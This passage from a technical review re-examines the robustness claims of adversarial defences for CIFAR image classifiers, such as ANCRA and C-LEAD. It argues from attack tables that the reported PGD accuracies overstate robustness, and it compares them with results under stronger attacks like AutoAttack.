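| Adversarial with ANCRA | 85.10% | 87.00% | 89.03% | 59.15% | 54.43% |
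| TRADES | 78.92% | 59.60% | 48.40% | 45.44% | – |
| TRADES with ANCRA | 81.70% | 82.74% | 82.96% | 59.70% | 61.68% |

The first ANCRA network was more accurate under PGD than on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an effective attack cannot raise accuracy. Of the 1,490 clean images the network got wrong, it must have got at least 393 right under PGD. FGSM also fooled the network on more images than PGD did.

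AutoAttack also overestimated robustness, though by less. On the first ANCRA network, trained on CIFAR-10, it left accuracy 4.7 points higher than adaptive PGD did, even though AutoAttack combines four attacks and adaptive PGD is a single attack. On CIFAR-100, the difference was 8.4 points. The CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 54.43%, and probably lower, because images classified correctly under one attack may have been misclassified under the other.

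Transfer results also show that two white-box attacks on TRADES with ANCRA, PGD and adaptive PGD, missed adversarial examples that they should have found. Examples computed on an ordinary TRADES network reduced the ANCRA network's accuracy to 60.66%, while white-box PGD left it at 82.96% and adaptive PGD at 61.68%. Zhou and colleagues present the transfer results as evidence of the best black-box robustness in their comparison.

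Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that reverse attention adds much robustness. They added it, without retraining, to three networks already trained with plain adversarial training, TRADES and a related method called MART. Accuracy under PGD rose by 31, 31 and 18 points, and clean accuracy fell slightly. The small change in clean accuracy suggests that most predicted labels stayed the same. An attacker could therefore compute adversarial examples on the original network, and most of them would presumably still fool the modified one. Zhou and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that reverse attention also improves robustness in deployment.

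The negative contrast does not hide the decision in this way. Adding it alone to TRADES raised accuracy from 48.40% to 54.18% under PGD, but only from 47.59% to 49.84% under C&W. Zhou and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for this version. TRADES alone reached 52.17% under PGD when they trained it with a higher learning rate, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

Zhou and colleagues ran an adaptive version of AutoAttack only on wide networks, so the results on those networks give the best estimate of what ANCRA adds.

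| Network | TRADES | TRADES with ANCRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 51.11% | 51.85% | 0.74 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 50.79% | 51.99% | 1.20 |

Both gains are smaller than the variation of up to 1.3 points that the paper reports for its main results. The 59.70% for the ResNet-18 also looks doubtful, because it would mean that this network was about eight points more robust than the much larger wide networks.

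ANCRA's features had looked close to ideal. In histograms for ordinary adversarial training, the cosine similarity between the features of clean images and those of images from other classes mostly lay between 0.1 and 0.5. With ANCRA, it lay between −0.05 and 0.1. The range for an image and its attacked copy narrowed from 0.85–0.99 to 0.95–0.99.

If the attacked copies came from ordinary PGD, as in the paper's feature plots, they are close to the originals partly because the attack failed. Reverse attention can also create the separation between classes. In the two-feature example, the images with features (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which falls to −0.69 after each is weighted by its own predicted class. However, an attacker still needs to change each original feature by only 0.2 to turn one image's features into the other's.

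### C-LEAD

Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, pretrain an encoder with a label-free contrastive loss. The anchor is an unaltered image, the positives are two attacked copies of it, one made with PGD and one with C&W, and the negatives are attacked copies of other images. They then freeze the encoder and train a linear layer for CIFAR-10. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues had already published ACL, which also pulls attacked views of an image together, although *C-LEAD* describes contrastive learning for adversarial defence as previously unexplored.

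The table gives their results at a budget of 0.03.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.78% | 31.27% | 21.55% |
| ResNet-34 | 53.23% | 61.01% | 58.66% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.28% | 68.67% | 59.85% |
| ResNet-50, undefended | 18.47% | 15.59% | 16.40% |

Ghosh and colleagues compare the network's 68.67% accuracy under PGD with published results for other adversarially trained networks and find it the highest. But FGSM, normally the weaker attack, reduced the same network's accuracy to 55.28%. Every image on which FGSM succeeded has an adversarial example within the budget, so the network's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 55.28%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 13.39% of the test images. One-step attacks were also more effective than PGD on the two smaller networks.

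The undefended network's result is another reason to doubt this PGD attack. The network kept 15.59% accuracy, while PGD at about the same budget reduced Park and colleagues' undefended cross-entropy network to zero. Too few steps, or steps that are too small, would explain the difference, and Ghosh and colleagues do not state how many steps they used. Raising the budget to 0.08 also had a modest effect on the defended ResNet-50, which kept 50.86% accuracy under FGSM and 57.56% under PGD.

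These results do not prove that gradient masking caused the pattern. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the encoder was trained on PGD and C&W examples but not FGSM examples, so it may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack used in training. A badly tuned PGD attack could also produce the same results on a network whose gradients are not masked.

The results do not prove that C-LEAD fails either. Its 55.28% accuracy under FGSM is close to that of the plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Zhou and colleagues' table, which kept 58.41% under FGSM and 42.14% under AutoAttack. C-LEAD might do about as well under AutoAttack. But a network can also have similar accuracy under FGSM and lose nearly all of it under a stronger attack. Mustafa and colleagues' network without adversarial training fell from 67.7% under FGSM to 27.2% under their own PGD. Ghosh and colleagues report no AutoAttack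 result, so C-LEAD's accuracy under that attack could be anywhere between zero and 55%.

It is also unclear whether the 93.38% clean accuracy listed for the ResNet-50 was measured before or after the contrastive training, so readers cannot tell how much the defence lowers clean accuracy.

### Claimed and remaining robustness

The table compares the robust accuracy first claimed for each CIFAR-10 defence with the lowest robust accuracy found under a stronger or better-suited attack. All perturbation budgets are within 0.002 of 8/255.

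| Defence | Attacked images in training | First claim | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | Unclear | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| MMC | No | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| MMC with adversarial training | Yes | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Triplet | Yes | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| MMA | Yes | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| Adversarial training with ANCRA | Yes | 89.03% | 54.43% |
| C-LEAD, ResNet-50 | Yes | 68.67% | 55.28% |

The last two figures are less secure than the others. ANCRA's comes from a single adaptive attack, and C-LEAD's from one gradient step.

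Without adversarial training, MMC lost all or nearly all of its accuracy under attack. So did SupCon on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy fell from 17.90% under PGD to 0.02% under AutoAttack. If the prototype conformity network also had no adversarial training, its result fits the same pattern. If it did have adversarial training, the result is stronger evidence against its loss function, because adversarial training alone would have left accuracy above 40%.

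For the adversarially trained networks, the relevant measure is the lead over a comparable baseline. The triplet term kept a lead of about three points. MMA no longer matched plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks but stayed ahead of it on MNIST. ANCRA appeared to lead TRADES by more than 30 points under PGD, but under adaptive AutoAttack its lead on wide networks was about one point. AFA led a well-trained baseline by about three points.

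A defence's originally reported robust accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy under later attacks. The triplet network's reported figure was 50.03%, compared with 55.0% for MMC with adversarial training, but the triplet network was four percentage points ahead after both were attacked again.

These cases are not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, and Croce and Hein could test only networks they could obtain or retrain. Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack exposed overestimates of more than ten points in 13 of 49 networks, although Talluri writes that it did so in most cases.

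Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they defeated may still improve robustness, but that any such claim needs to be tested with a strong adaptive attack. They also warn against assuming that adding adversarial training will fix a weak defence. Many of the combinations they examined were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training failed to find the adversarial examples that the network needed to learn from.
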